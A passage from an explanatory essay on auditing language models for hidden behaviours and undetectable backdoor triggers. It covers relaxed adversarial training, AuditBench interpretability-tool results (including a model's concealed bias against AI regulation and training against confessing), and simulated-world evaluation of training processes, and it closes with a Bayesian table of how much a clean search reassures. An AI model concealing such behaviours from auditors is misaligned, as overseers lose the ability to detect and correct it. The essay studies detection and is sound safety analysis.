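In ordinary adversarial training, developers find an input that makes a model fail and train the model to handle it better. Christiano and Hubinger's idea would let them also train against inputs that nobody can yet produce, such as a message containing the factors of RSA-2048, by describing them. In Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training, an adversary describes such an input, and an overseer estimates how likely the model would be to behave unacceptably if it received one. Training then penalises the model according to that estimate and the chance that such an input will ever arrive.

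The estimate is hard to make because the overseer has neither the real factors nor a convincing fake. The overseer would have to work out what the model would do by examining its internals, which would take a much better understanding of them than researchers have now.

A trigger has to be somewhere in the weights, so auditors can also search for it by examining a model's internals. On the easiest AuditBench models, five tools for doing this raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. They still helped in some cases. With a tool that breaks a model's activity down into recognisable features, the auditor discovered one model's hidden bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 attempts, compared with one in 16 by chat alone.

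A newer method retrains a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that this can expose hidden behaviours. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger, and the training examples don't have to resemble the behaviour closely. The evidence so far comes from controlled settings and doesn't include a comparison with other auditing methods.

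In *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, suggests judging the training process instead of the finished weights. Kalai treats the process as a program that developers can run many times. They would build many simulated worlds, each with its own training data and inhabitants, and train a new model in each. They could then let events run their course and see whether the model caused a disaster, which nobody could safely do in reality.

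If the simulated worlds are independent draws from one distribution, the rule of three applies. After 300 worlds without a disaster, developers could be 95% confident that the process leads to disaster in fewer than 1% of such worlds. But that is a lot of training runs for a 1% bound. The bound applies to the real world only if the real world could plausibly have come from the same distribution, and Kalai acknowledges that designing such a distribution is a problem. A guarantee about the process would also not protect against someone tampering with the weights afterwards.

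### How much a clean search is worth

How much a search that finds nothing should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to find a fault. Let d be the probability that the search would find a fault if the model had one. If people check each suspected fault and dismiss the false alarms, then after a search that finds nothing,

odds of a fault = odds before the search × (1 − d)

The table uses success rates from AuditBench as values of d.

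| Search that found nothing | d | Chance of a fault, if it was 10% before | Chance of a fault, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the best tool | 58.0% | 4.5% | 30% |
| One attempt by chat alone | 35.5% | 6.7% | 39% |
| One attempt on the hardest models, average tool | 22.2% | 8.0% | 44% |
| Any search for an undetectable trigger | 0% | 10% | 50% |

Even with the best tool, an unsuccessful search only roughly halves an initial 10% chance of a fault, and d may be lower for faults that nobody planted.

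Repeating a search helps less than its average miss rate suggests. The AuditBench auditor, using only chat, recognised an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. If a faulty model is equally likely to have either behaviour, one attempt misses it about 40% of the time. Five attempts would all miss it about 11% of the time, because the auditor tends to keep missing the deferential models. The figure would be only 1% if each attempt had a fresh 40% chance of missing.

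A different tool can be more useful than another attempt with the same one. With transcripts from Petri, the auditor recognised the concern for animals in only 37 of 64 attempts, but the deference in 41. One attempt with the transcripts and one without would miss the fault about 15% of the time, compared with 27% for two attempts by chat alone. (This assumes that attempts on the same behaviour are independent.)

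No combination of searches would reduce the chance that a model has an undetectable trigger. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has an 8% chance of an ordinary fault, which a search would find nine times out of ten, and a 2% chance of a trigger that no search can find. If a search finds nothing, the chance of an ordinary fault falls to about 0.9%, while the chance of a trigger rises slightly to about 2.2%. To lower the chance of a trigger, the evaluator would need a different kind of evidence, such as reliable records of what went into training and who could change the weights.
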